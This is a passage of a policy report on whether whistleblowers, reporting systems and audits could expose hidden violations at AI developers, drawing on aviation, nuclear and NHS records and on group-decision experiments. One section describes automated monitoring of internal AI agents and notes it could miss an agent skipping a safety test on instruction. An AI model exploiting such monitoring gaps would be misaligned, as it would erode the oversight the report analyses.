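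The philosopher M. Dentith, whom Hagen cites, adds that none of the three people who exposed these scandals had taken part in the conspiracy. They were insiders who came across it through their work. This is encouraging for detection, because people who work near a violation may witness it even if they have no role in it. However, compartmentalisation keeps such people away from the violation.

Grimes's original model also has a mathematical error. The chance that a secret has already come out can fall as the people who know it die, which is impossible because nobody can undo a leak. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) corrects this by adding up the risk over time. It also measures time in weeks instead of years, which changes the results for very large groups. In the original model, exposure becomes 95% likely after about three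 years for 714,000 drug company employees. In the later one, it takes 45 weeks for 887,000 employees, at almost the same annual leak rate. The results differ because φ can never exceed one per unit of time, whatever the unit. For groups as small as an AI developer's staff, the choice of unit matters much less than the choice of p.

### Whether whistleblowers could verify an AI agreement

The assumption that someone will talk also matters for treaties. If governments agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems, each would want to check that the others complied. But a government has more ways to silence people than a company does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking, based on 18 expert interviews and earlier research. Three use technology, such as security features in AI chips or sensors attached to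 them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

The people-based methods are cheap and could start quickly. They work because large groups build AI models, and it is hard for a large group to collude without anyone revealing it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in developers' publications and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Developers compile these lists by different rules, and the lists leave out many possible witnesses, such as the staff who build data centres. They also show how many people worked on a model, which can be far more than the number who could identify a given violation.

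A developer or government that planned to cheat would involve as few people as possible. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A violator might use only a small, well-vetted group and keep it under surveillance, possibly with security as the official reason. This would reduce both m and r in the detection formula. If all 287 GPT-4 contributors had known of a violation, and each had a 50% chance of recognising it and a 10% chance of then reporting it, a report would have been almost certain. With ten people chosen for loyalty, each with the same chance of recognising the violation but only a 2% chance of then reporting it, the chance of a report would be about 10%.

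It may be hard to keep the group that small. A government that wanted to hide a violation from security features in chips might need people to find flaws in the hardware or tamper with it. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said that many people in the company would by default know of a change to an existing design, because the process requires several approvals. Someone who hides a data centre under water may have to hire one of the few firms that can build there. Every extra step to evade a technical check involves more people who could report the violation, so whistleblowers are more useful alongside technical checks than alone.

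Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of the claims that their employer makes to inspectors, which would also address divided knowledge. Suppose the 2,000-person company must declare which version it tested, and the 60 people who know which version customers received can read the declaration. Each of them can now notice the mismatch alone, whereas nobody could under strict separation. With 60 informed people and a 10% chance of reporting, the formula gives a 95% chance of a report. Tripling the reporting rate of a single witness would achieve far less. The measure would help less if the 60 shared the same fears, or if few of them read the declaration.

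Interviews can reveal a violation even when the people interviewed do not realise they have seen one. An inspector who asks both the evaluator and the training engineer for the version number can find the mismatch even if neither suspects anything. Baker and colleagues propose limiting the questions to an agreed scope to protect trade secrets. Interviewees could still lie, and inspectors have no reliable way to tell. The ideas come from a working paper without formal peer review, and nobody has tried them on an AI agreement.

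### Fewer human witnesses

As AI systems do more of the work of building AI, fewer people may see each step. Baker and colleagues expect this to weaken checks that rely on staff, although they think people might remain as managers, data centre workers and overseers of AI systems.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports figures that Anthropic published about its own research. By Anthropic's measure, its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

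Anthropic's technical staff has meanwhile continued to grow, according to the Russian article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), which describes a later study by the company. But fewer people see any one piece of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company's engineers each produce, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If five engineers used to carry out a training step and one now supervises agents that do it, the chance of a report falls from 23% to 5%, assuming each person has the same 50% chance of recognising a violation and 10% chance of reporting it. If the supervisor has time to read only a fifth of what the agents produce, the chance falls to 1%.

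That last assumption may be close to reality. Anthropic estimated that in some teams, reading everything from staff members' sessions with Claude could take more than half the working week. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which covers the same study, reports that by August, the agents employees directed were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. But those agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, so people were still making many of the decisions.

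The study also found that the share of junior staff among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026. If AI agents take over routine checks like the ones that let junior staff expose Theranos, a company may lose some of its best-placed witnesses. However, Anthropic did not run an experiment and was growing quickly at the time, so AI may be only part of the reason for the shift.

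Automated monitoring could make up for some of the lost witnesses. At any given time in August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked all their actions. It flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person. A monitor that reads every transcript can connect facts from teams that never meet. But someone has to specify what it looks for, and it might not flag an agent that skips a safety test on a manager's instructions.

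Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would then be witnesses.

METR studied Anthropic's research between August and October 2026 and found that researchers mainly used the models as assistants, not as replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. It is therefore too early to assume that human witnesses are disappearing, although METR also saw signs that autonomous work could soon become more important. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers track how automation affects people's ability to oversee AI research. Counting the people who understand each step of a release would show directly whether m is falling.

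### Paying for true reports without attracting false ones

Economic models of whistleblower rewards focus on the decision to report, which the detection formula reduces to the single number r. In the simplest model, an employee who cares only about money reports if the expected reward exceeds her personal cost. Suppose being dismissed and losing company shares would cost her $400,000, and half of all true reports succeed. She will then report only if the reward exceeds $800,000.

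A liar makes the same calculation with a lower chance of success. If false accusations succeed 10% of the time and cost the liar just as much, only a reward above $4 million would tempt him. Any amount between $800,000 and $4 million would therefore attract the honest employee but not the liar. If 40% of false accusations succeed, the liar's threshold drops to $1 million, and the government has to set the reward between $800,000 and $1 million to attract only the honest employee.

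The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati included both whistleblowers' personal losses and false reports in a formal model in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016). In the model, the best reward rises with whistleblowers' personal losses over one range and falls over another.

A limit on the reward can produce such a pattern. The reward should stay below the sanction, because otherwise a company and an employee could profit from a staged violation. With a fine of $1 million and a reward of $1.2 million, they could arrange a breach, report it and share $200,000 of public money. If the employee's personal cost rises from $400,000 to $600,000, the reward she needs rises from $800,000 to $1.2 million. No reward below the fine would then persuade her, so the government might as well offer nothing and spend the money on something else. The limit is tight for AI, since employees may hold shares worth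 far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

The risk of false reports has a similarly uneven effect on the best reward. Givati's later article on tax and securities law, *Of snitches and riches* (2018), argues that a government may need to pay more, not less, when liars are more likely to succeed, because false reports weaken a company's reason to obey the law. If a violation carries a 50% chance of a fine and compliance carries none, compliance lowers the risk by 50 percentage points. If false accusations give even a compliant company a 20% chance of a fine, compliance lowers the risk by only 30 points. A larger reward could restore the incentive to comply by bringing in more true reports, as long as it does not attract too many additional liars.

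*A theory of whistleblower rewards* also compares paying whistleblowers with hiring investigators, and finds that rewards are better when the risk of false reports is small. For a mismatched checkpoint, this conclusion depends on whether any employee knows enough to report. Investigators with the power to demand documents can request both the evaluation record and the release record. If they compared the versions for a randomly chosen quarter of releases, they would catch about a quarter of the mismatches, even if no employee knew both which version was evaluated and which was released. In the earlier example, the chance that a single informed employee would report was 5%, or 15% with a reward.

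Governments can also discourage false reports by punishing them. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino model rewards together with penalties for fraudulent reports and the accuracy of courts in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*. They find that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards and tougher penalties for fraudulent reports. Such a programme needs courts that rarely make mistakes, so it would fail in countries with weak institutions. They also note that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several US programmes, despite frequent claims that rewards encourage them.

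An AI employee who sees only part of a violation can make a false report without lying. Suppose an evaluator is 60% sure that the company released a version she did not test. A correct report would earn her $800,000. A wrong one would cost her $200,000, because a court would mistake her error for fraud, and retaliation would cost her $400,000 either way. Her expected gain from reporting is zero. If she could look at the release record and it made her 95% sure, her expected gain would rise to $350,000. Without the record, the reward would have to be about $1.38 million to give her the same incentive. Access to one document can therefore be worth more to a potential reporter than a large increase in the reward, and tougher penalties for false reports make that access more valuable.

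### Reporting inside the company or outside it

An employee may prevent a violation by reporting it inside the company before a release. A regulator's reward can discourage this, because regulators usually pay only after a violation has occurred. Iwasaki (2025) models the choice between internal and external reporting and finds that as the external reward grows, the likelihood of internal reporting first rises and then falls to zero. The best reward size depends on how society weighs prevention through internal reports against deterrence through external ones.

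A modest external reward could cause this rise by giving managers a reason to take internal complaints seriously, since an employee they ignore might go to the regulator. A very large reward, however, gives the employee a reason to say nothing until the company has broken the rule. In the mismatched checkpoint case, an engineer who noticed the problem a week before the release could prevent the violation with one message, or wait a week and claim the money.

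This conflict arises only for an employee who understands the problem early. Many people at a company where knowledge is divided would start with a suspicion and need to ask colleagues about it, which is already a form of internal reporting. A reward paid only for external reports could discourage them from asking the questions that would turn a suspicion into knowledge.

### Why people report

The calculations so far assume that whistleblowers want money, but only some do. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, at least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, while money played some role in 27%, although rewards were seldom available. Whistleblowers have good reason to present themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to try to allow for this.

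The best policy on whistleblowers depends on why employees report, because people with different motives respond to different things. The economists Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur showed this in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2009), where they studied how readily a regulator should act on tips and how severely it should punish the companies it catches. They found that, in general, the regulator should neither pursue every tip nor impose the highest possible penalty.

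An evaluator who reports a skipped test to clear her conscience will do so whatever the regulator does afterwards, so the regulator can choose which tips to pursue without losing hers. A colleague who wants to prevent harm would stay silent if he thought the regulator ignored most tips, and a larger reward might not change his mind. He might also hesitate if the penalty could bankrupt the company and put his friends out of work. A severe penalty, by contrast, attracts an employee with a grudge and may tempt her to exaggerate. A regulator that sees only the tip cannot easily tell which of these motives is behind it.

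All three know that the company skipped a test. Motive can also affect whether an employee finds out about a violation, since people who care about safety may read the framework more closely. Laboratory experiments can test whether a payment weakens moral motives.

### Protecting the reporter by revealing less

Even a well-chosen reward may fail if the company can work out who reported. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). One person observes another's wrongdoing and can report it to an authority, but the wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate if the authority acts. If the authority acts only when it receives a report, any action reveals that the person reported. The threat then deters all reports, and the authority may wrongly conclude that there is no wrongdoing.

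Their solution is for the authority to sometimes act without a report and sometimes do nothing when it has one, so that its action is a less reliable sign of a report. Suppose that a regulator inspects an AI developer only after a tip, and that the developer dismisses its sole informed evaluator whenever an inspection takes place. A tip raises her risk of dismissal from 0% to 100%. If the regulator instead inspects 25% of the time without a tip and 75% of the time with one, a tip raises her risk by only 50 percentage points. If dismissal would cost her $400,000, the expected cost of reporting falls from $400,000 to $200,000, and a smaller reward can persuade her to report.

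This protection requires the regulator to sometimes inspect a company that has done nothing wrong and to ignore a quarter of true tips. The regulator could instead act on every tip and carry out more random inspections, but this would be more expensive. Random inspections can also find violations that no employee has recognised, although the model's result does not depend on this.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that the reporter knows about the wrongdoing and that the wrongdoer knows who she is. Both assumptions fit a highly compartmentalised company with one informed employee. If only she knows both version numbers, any detailed report points to her, however the regulator times its inspections. If 12 people know them, the company may be unwilling to dismiss all 12 suspects. Compartmentalisation can therefore reduce r as well as m, because employees have more to fear from reporting a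 violation when fewer people could have reported it.

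## Records of reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and health care

A regulator can learn from employees who each know only part of the story. Aviation, nuclear power and health care have long run systems in which staff can report an odd event without being able to explain it, and specialists look for patterns across many reports. None of these systems pays people to report, so their records show how much people will report for other reasons. The disasters these systems missed show where the approach fails.

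### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

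The FAA, the US aviation regulator, started a national reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but it achieved little in its first year. The FAA could fine pilots or suspend their licences for the mistakes they reported, so they had good reason to hesitate. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting. It asked NASA to collect the reports instead, since NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

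The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) offers reporters limited immunity. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend her licence for unintentionally breaking a rule if she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of the day she should have become aware of it. It may still record the violation. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence, nor anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

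The FAA can keep this promise without knowing who reports. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA stamps with the date and sends back without keeping a copy. The pilot needs to show the strip only if the FAA later hears of the violation from someone else, to prove that she reported it in time. The FAA has agreed not to ask NASA for the reports or use them in enforcement, unless they concern crimes or accidents. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

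NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff handle each report. Two analysts, chosen from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read it within five working days. They may call the reporter to clarify a detail. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. They then remove everything that could identify a person, put the most useful records in a public database and destroy the originals. When a report points to a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it.

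The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It received 106,087 in 2023, and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 250 reports. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports and mechanics 3%. Immunity is probably worth more to pilots, because a controller can see a pilot stray from her altitude, whereas a mechanic's mistake may stay hidden inside a wing, and this may partly explain the difference.

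In 2023, NASA issued an alert about a fault very like a mismatched checkpoint. Aircraft waiting near a navigation beacon called Gipper fly in a loop, and the pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for it. A crew that followed its chart correctly could therefore turn in a direction the controller did not expect. An FAA office then confirmed the discrepancy and promised corrected charts by October. NASA does not record whether the alert drew on one report or several, but someone had to compare the two charts to find the discrepancy.

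Other hazards become visible only when analysts combine many reports. Since 2007 the ASRS staff and the FAA have studied wake turbulence, the disturbed air that an aircraft leaves behind. A pilot who flies into it feels a jolt and may know little about the aircraft ahead. The analysts record the strength of each jolt, the types of aircraft and the distance between them, so they can look for combinations that repeatedly cause trouble.

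Combining reports can reveal a mismatch that no single reporter has recognised. Suppose two charts disagree, and 60 pilots have used one, 40 controllers have used the other, and nobody has seen both. If each person has only a 5% chance of reporting what they saw, and they act independently, analysts have a 95% chance of hearing from at least one pilot and an 87% chance of hearing from at least one controller. They therefore have an 83% chance of receiving both halves of the mismatch.

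This works only if something prompts people to report. A pilot writes to NASA because a controller objected to her turn. In the hypothetical AI company, neither the evaluators nor the training team noticed anything unusual, so neither would have thought to file a report.

### Programmes inside the airlines

US airlines also run their own schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. Employees report to a committee that usually has one member each from the airline, the FAA and the employees' union. The committee tries to agree on a remedy, which is often extra training instead of a penalty. It rejects reports of crimes and of deliberate disregard for safety. Because the airline and the regulator are both represented, the committee can get a faulty procedure changed, whereas NASA can only send an alert. Companies may also send copies of their internal reports to NASA, so a warning no longer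 has to stay inside one airline, as one did in 1974.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs such a programme for smaller operators. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, or 1.4 reports per event, so some events had reports from more than one person.

Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests seasonal effects, better training and safer flying as explanations, but adds that people may have left more incidents unreported.

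### Allegations to the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants, punishes violations and takes reports about them itself. Anyone, including plant employees and contractors, can make an allegation anonymously. The NRC defines an allegation as a claim of impropriety or inadequacy "the validity of which has not been established", so a worker can report a suspicion without proof.

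Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 forbids employers to retaliate against nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can take separate action against the employer.

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, compared with 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. It substantiated 18% of the 2024 reactor cases. For users of other nuclear materials, such as hospitals and fuel plants, the figure was 39%, with some concerns still open. A regulator that invites people to report suspicions should expect most of them to be wrong or unprovable, so a low substantiation rate does not mean that the reporters acted in bad faith.

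Retaliation was the most common subject of complaint. Only 41% of the retaliation complaints from reactor workers in 2024 contained enough facts to justify further inquiry. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of them, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Workers had withdrawn most of the few that had been closed. According to *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC opened more retaliation investigations in the following fiscal year, but still far fewer than before the pandemic.

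The NRC also treats the number of allegations as a warning sign. If many workers at one plant go to the regulator, they may have stopped trusting their managers. The typical operating plant had three allegations from people on site in 2024, while Saint Lucie in Florida had 20, up from four the year before. In June 2024 an inspection team interviewed 12 people from four departments at Saint Lucie, but none from operations, and concluded that staff felt free to raise concerns. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations and found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors.

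A high count can also be a false alarm. Allegations at Quad Cities, a plant in Illinois, rose from three to 11 in the same year, but inspectors talked to 179 people there and judged the working environment adequate. A later NRC table lists only three allegations at Saint Lucie in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. Follow-up inspectors found no new problems there, so it is more likely that the plant improved than that its workers gave up reporting.

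The NRC failed much more seriously at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer there, noticed that during refuelling the operators of one reactor routinely moved all of its hot fuel into a storage pool, although the plant's safety analysis allowed for moving only part of it. Sometimes they did so well before the required cooling time had passed. His managers resisted his warnings for more than a year. TIME magazine reported in 1996 that when he went to the NRC, he learned that officials had known about the practice for a decade. Galatis had recognised the violation by comparing the practice with the plant's licence, but the officials had not treated it as one. After he and the press made the matter public, all three of the site's reactors were out of service by the spring of 1996, and the oldest never restarted.

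### Guardians in England's health service

England has more than 1,500 Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, people within health care organisations whom colleagues can approach in confidence. The scheme grew out of a scandal at Stafford Hospital, where patients suffered severe neglect between 2005 and 2009 and staff raised concerns with little effect. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the inquiry, later reviewed how the National Health Service (NHS) treats employees who speak up, and his 2015 report led to the creation of the guardians.

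A guardian will listen to almost any concern. The table draws on *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026), published by the National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported the guardians. The last row covers only people who gave feedback.

| | 2017/18 | 2019/20 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7,087 | 16,199 | 37,770 |
| Involved patient safety or quality | 32.0% | 23.0% | 17.5% |
| Anonymous | 17.7% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
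| Involved perceived harm for speaking up | 5.1% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Would speak up again | Not available | 85.3% | 75.9% |

The number of patient safety cases almost tripled, but their share of all cases fell. Most of the growth in total cases came from complaints about colleagues' behaviour and concerns about staff wellbeing. A guardian who hears every kind of concern may notice an early sign of danger in what looks like a quarrel, but also has to find the safety problems among many other cases.

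The evidence on whether organisations act on concerns is discouraging. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) cites the 2025 NHS staff survey, in which 71.1% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice but only 55.5% trusted their organisation to act on them. For concerns of any kind, the figures were 61.5% and 47.6%. Confidence in speaking up had fallen to a five-year low. These figures measure trust, and staff may not hear about corrections that their reports prompted. But the case data do not include how many concerns led to a change, so they cannot show that the staff are wrong.

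The guardians' own feedback has similar limits. In 2025/26, people answered the question about speaking up again in only about a quarter of cases. The share who said they would fell partly because more people answered that they did not know (14.3%, compared with 6.5% in 2019/20). Guardians also made 184 calls to the national office's support team, of which 37% were for help with the role itself, often because leaders gave them too little support or time.

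The National Guardian's Office closed in June 2026. Its *Annual report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026) attributes the closure to the Dash Review, a government-commissioned review of patient safety bodies. Hospitals and other providers are taking over some of its duties, while NHS England and the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, take the rest. The guardians remain because the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires organisations to have them. NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up data collection* (2026), published in July, explains how to keep recording their cases.

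In October 2026 the government dropped a related plan to merge the Health Services Safety Investigations Body into the Care Quality Commission, as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports. The MP Helen Morgan had warned in an opinion piece, *Andy Burnham risks another Mid Staffs scandal*, that the merger would end the body's guarantee of anonymity to staff who report unsafe care. The reversal did not concern the guardians' national office.

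### Company hotlines and later lawsuits

These figures do not show whether more reporting makes an organisation safer. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied a related question in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They used records of more than a million reports from over 900 publicly traded US companies, provided by NAVEX, which runs internal hotlines. Allowing for characteristics such as company size, the researchers compared the number of reports each company received with the government fines and significant lawsuits it later faced.

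Companies where reporting was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies, had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over the next three years. A busy hotline may therefore be a good sign rather than a sign of trouble, because many reports inside an organisation can mean that staff trust it. The NRC's reading of Saint Lucie does not contradict this, because those workers had gone to the regulator, and many reports to an outsider can mean that staff distrust their organisation.

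Stubben and Welch could not randomly assign companies to receive more reports, so good management could explain both results. Suppose well-run companies receive 20 reports per 1,000 employees and 10% of them face a lawsuit, while badly run ones receive 10 reports and 20% face a lawsuit. Companies with more reports would have fewer lawsuits even if nobody acted on the reports. A badly run company could then double its reports with a poster campaign without reducing its risk of a lawsuit. The study also covers only one provider's customers, and lawsuits and fines reflect only the wrongdoing that outsiders discovered.

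In a 2020 article in Harvard Business Review, Stubben and Welch reported that, in the records they studied, managers substantiated second-hand reports more often than first-hand ones. First-hand reports are often about the reporter's own treatment at work, which can be hard to prove, while second-hand reports more often concern matters such as fraud. A company that dismissed second-hand reports would lose some of its most useful ones, even though hearsay is not better evidence of the same event.

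### What reporters receive in place of money

| System | Main benefit to the reporter | Who may know the reporter's name | Who can order a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | No fine or suspension for an accidental violation | NASA, until it returns the strip | The FAA or another body that receives an alert |
| Airline programmes | Usually training instead of a penalty | The review committee | The airline and the FAA |
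| NRC allegations | Legal protection against retaliation | NRC staff | The NRC |
| NHS guardians | Confidential advice and support | The guardian | The employer |
| Company hotlines | A channel that often allows anonymity | Whoever handles the report, unless it is anonymous | The employer |

These organisations can accept very weak evidence because no money depends on a report. NASA can read a pilot's account without first deciding whether she is right, and a mistaken report only takes up some of an analyst's time. Programmes that pay for information generally have to demand stronger evidence, since they pay only for reports that produce results. An evaluator who is only 60% sure of a violation has little reason to avoid a system like NASA's, but she might face a heavy penalty under a scheme that punishes false claims.

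Immunity appeals only to people who might otherwise be penalised. It helps a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude, but not a colleague who only watched her. An evaluator who did her own job properly would be in the colleague's position. The training engineer who forgot to tell her about five more weeks of training might value immunity, if he realised his mistake.

Confidentiality depends on how many people could have made a report. The NRC does not publish allegation counts for most small holders of nuclear materials, because an employer with few staff could guess who had complained. NASA can publish more detail, because thousands of pilots might have experienced the event that a report describes.

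### What managers can still hide

Reporting systems designed for honest mistakes are poorly suited to exposing deliberate concealment. The engineers who wrote Volkswagen's cheating software could not have claimed immunity under rules like the FAA's, because they acted on purpose. Guardians and hotline staff usually pass concerns to the organisation's own managers, who may be the people responsible. At Stafford Hospital, other staff threatened the nurse Helene Donnelly for reporting that senior colleagues in the emergency department were pressing staff to falsify waiting times.

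People also cannot report a hazard that a company has hidden from them. Before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, most pilots did not know that the aircraft's MCAS software existed. Boeing described it to airlines only after the crash. In November, a US captain complained to ASRS that the flight manual was inadequate, but the 737 MAX stayed in service. The Dallas Morning News reported the complaint the following March, after the second crash.

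A regulator with investigators can go further, but managers can mislead it too. From 1999, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had to replace clogged air filters unusually often, and in 2000 workers photographed rust-coloured deposits on the reactor's lid. In autumn 2001 the NRC wanted the plant shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the operator argued for a delay and the NRC let the plant run until February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information.

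Part of the NRC's current record depends on companies reporting honestly on themselves. In 2024, 48% of the concerns about deliberate or reckless violations came from licence holders acting in their official capacity, often after they had begun investigating their own staff or managers. The NRC cannot count on these reports when the people responsible for making them are hiding the violation.

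## Laboratory experiments on sharing facts and paying for reports

Experimenters control who knows which facts and who gets paid for reporting, so they can test how one more fact or the promise of a payment changes what people do. Records of real reporting systems cannot show this, and they leave out everyone who noticed nothing. Psychologists have mainly studied whether groups put together facts scattered among their members, while economists have mainly studied whether people report wrongdoing they already know about.

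### Three candidates for student president

In the standard experiment on scattered facts, a group has to choose the best of several options. The members together have enough information to identify the best one, but the information each member has alone favors a worse one. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Other students had rated the 16 facts about each candidate as good, bad or neutral. In one version of the task, every member read the same misleading selection of bad facts about candidate A, while the good facts about him were divided among the members. The balance in the table is the number of good facts minus the number of bad ones.

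| Candidate | All the facts | Balance | What each member read | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good, 4 bad | +4 | 2 good, 4 bad | −2 |
| B | 4 good, 4 bad | 0 | 4 good, 1 bad | +3 |
| C | 4 good, 4 bad | 0 | 1 good, 1 bad | 0 |

Each member had a different pair of A's good points, so the group could have listed all eight if everyone had mentioned their two. Stasser and Titus had even warned the students that others might know things they did not.

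Of the 18 groups whose members had all the facts from the start, 83% chose A, compared with 24% of the 21 groups with the facts split as in the table. Discussion made matters slightly worse in the groups with split facts. The share of students who preferred A fell from 25% to 20%, and the share who preferred B rose from 61% to 75%.

Stasser and Titus had expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at first, so in another version they gave half of each group facts that favoured B and the other half facts that favoured C. Only 12% of those groups chose A, the best candidate. In both versions, every group that chose him had at least two members who had preferred him before the discussion.

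Their explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it, and that people tend to bring up facts that support what they already think. Discussion therefore repeats what everyone has read and adds little new information.

The result has held up well across 65 such studies, which Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined in a 2012 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research). *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group* reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. That figure could compare probabilities or odds, and meta-analyses often compare odds. If fully informed groups succeed 80% of the time, groups with a hidden profile would succeed 10% of the time if the figure compares probabilities,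 or 33% if it compares odds.

### When the teams do meet

Suppose the hypothetical company holds a release meeting for eight people. All eight know that the model has been approved. One of them also knows which checkpoint the evaluators tested, and another knows which checkpoint customers will get. If each person has a 20% chance of mentioning each fact they know, there is an 83% chance that someone mentions the approval, but only a 36% chance that someone mentions either checkpoint. If the person who knows the other checkpoint then notices the mismatch half the time, the group has about an 18% chance of catching it.

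People may choose wrongly even after every fact has been shared. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had participants read their own information about job applicants and then, instead of holding a discussion, read a written one that contained all the facts. Most of those whose first information had misled them still missed the best applicant. GM's committee of engineers may have had the same trouble. They had already classed the stalls as an inconvenience, so further facts about stalling would have seemed to them like more details of an inconvenience.

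A mismatched checkpoint should be easier to identify than a good candidate, because checking whether two versions match doesn't require weighing merits against faults. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992) tested whether groups do better when they believe a problem has a definite answer. Students read a murder mystery with the clues divided among them. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, and others believed they would have to make a judgement without it. The culprit was identified by 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence, compared with 35% of the others.

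How a company words an agenda item may therefore matter. Somebody can look up the answer to "Is this the file that the evaluators tested?", but "Is this model ready?" requires a judgement. A group deciding whether five more weeks of training brought a "substantial" increase in ability is likely to settle on whatever most of its members believed before the meeting.

Paying for the right answer seems to help less. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants according to the quality of the group's choice, so everyone wanted the same outcome, but the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. The experiment did not involve reporting wrongdoing, but it suggests that a reward won't necessarily lead colleagues to pool what they know. People who want to find the answer can still fail to realise that the group needs a dull fact from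 their own notes.

A facilitator whose job is to draw out the facts might do more. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this idea, with 1,475 people in 281 groups. In each group, five strangers discussed by text chat which of three invented cities should host a sporting event. The best city had six more good facts than bad ones and the runner-up had two more, but each member's own facts favoured the runner-up. Some groups had no help, and others saw one message at the start encouraging everyone to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator with no facts about the cities, either a sixth participant or the AI model GPT-4o. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone spoke and to tally pros and cons. The AI wrote to the group every 90 seconds.

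The AI facilitator got groups to share more, mainly by drawing out their least active members. Neither it nor the human facilitators significantly changed which city the groups chose. Sharing was still incomplete, and in a hidden profile the facts that nobody mentions may be the ones that would change the answer. A more skilled facilitator could well do better, since GPT-4o was already an old model when the study was published in a journal in October 2026, and the human facilitators were participants without professional training. Still, a chairperson who only asks everyone to contribute is a weak safeguard. With a checklist that requires both version numbers, nobody has to decide that they are worth mentioning.

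### When they do not

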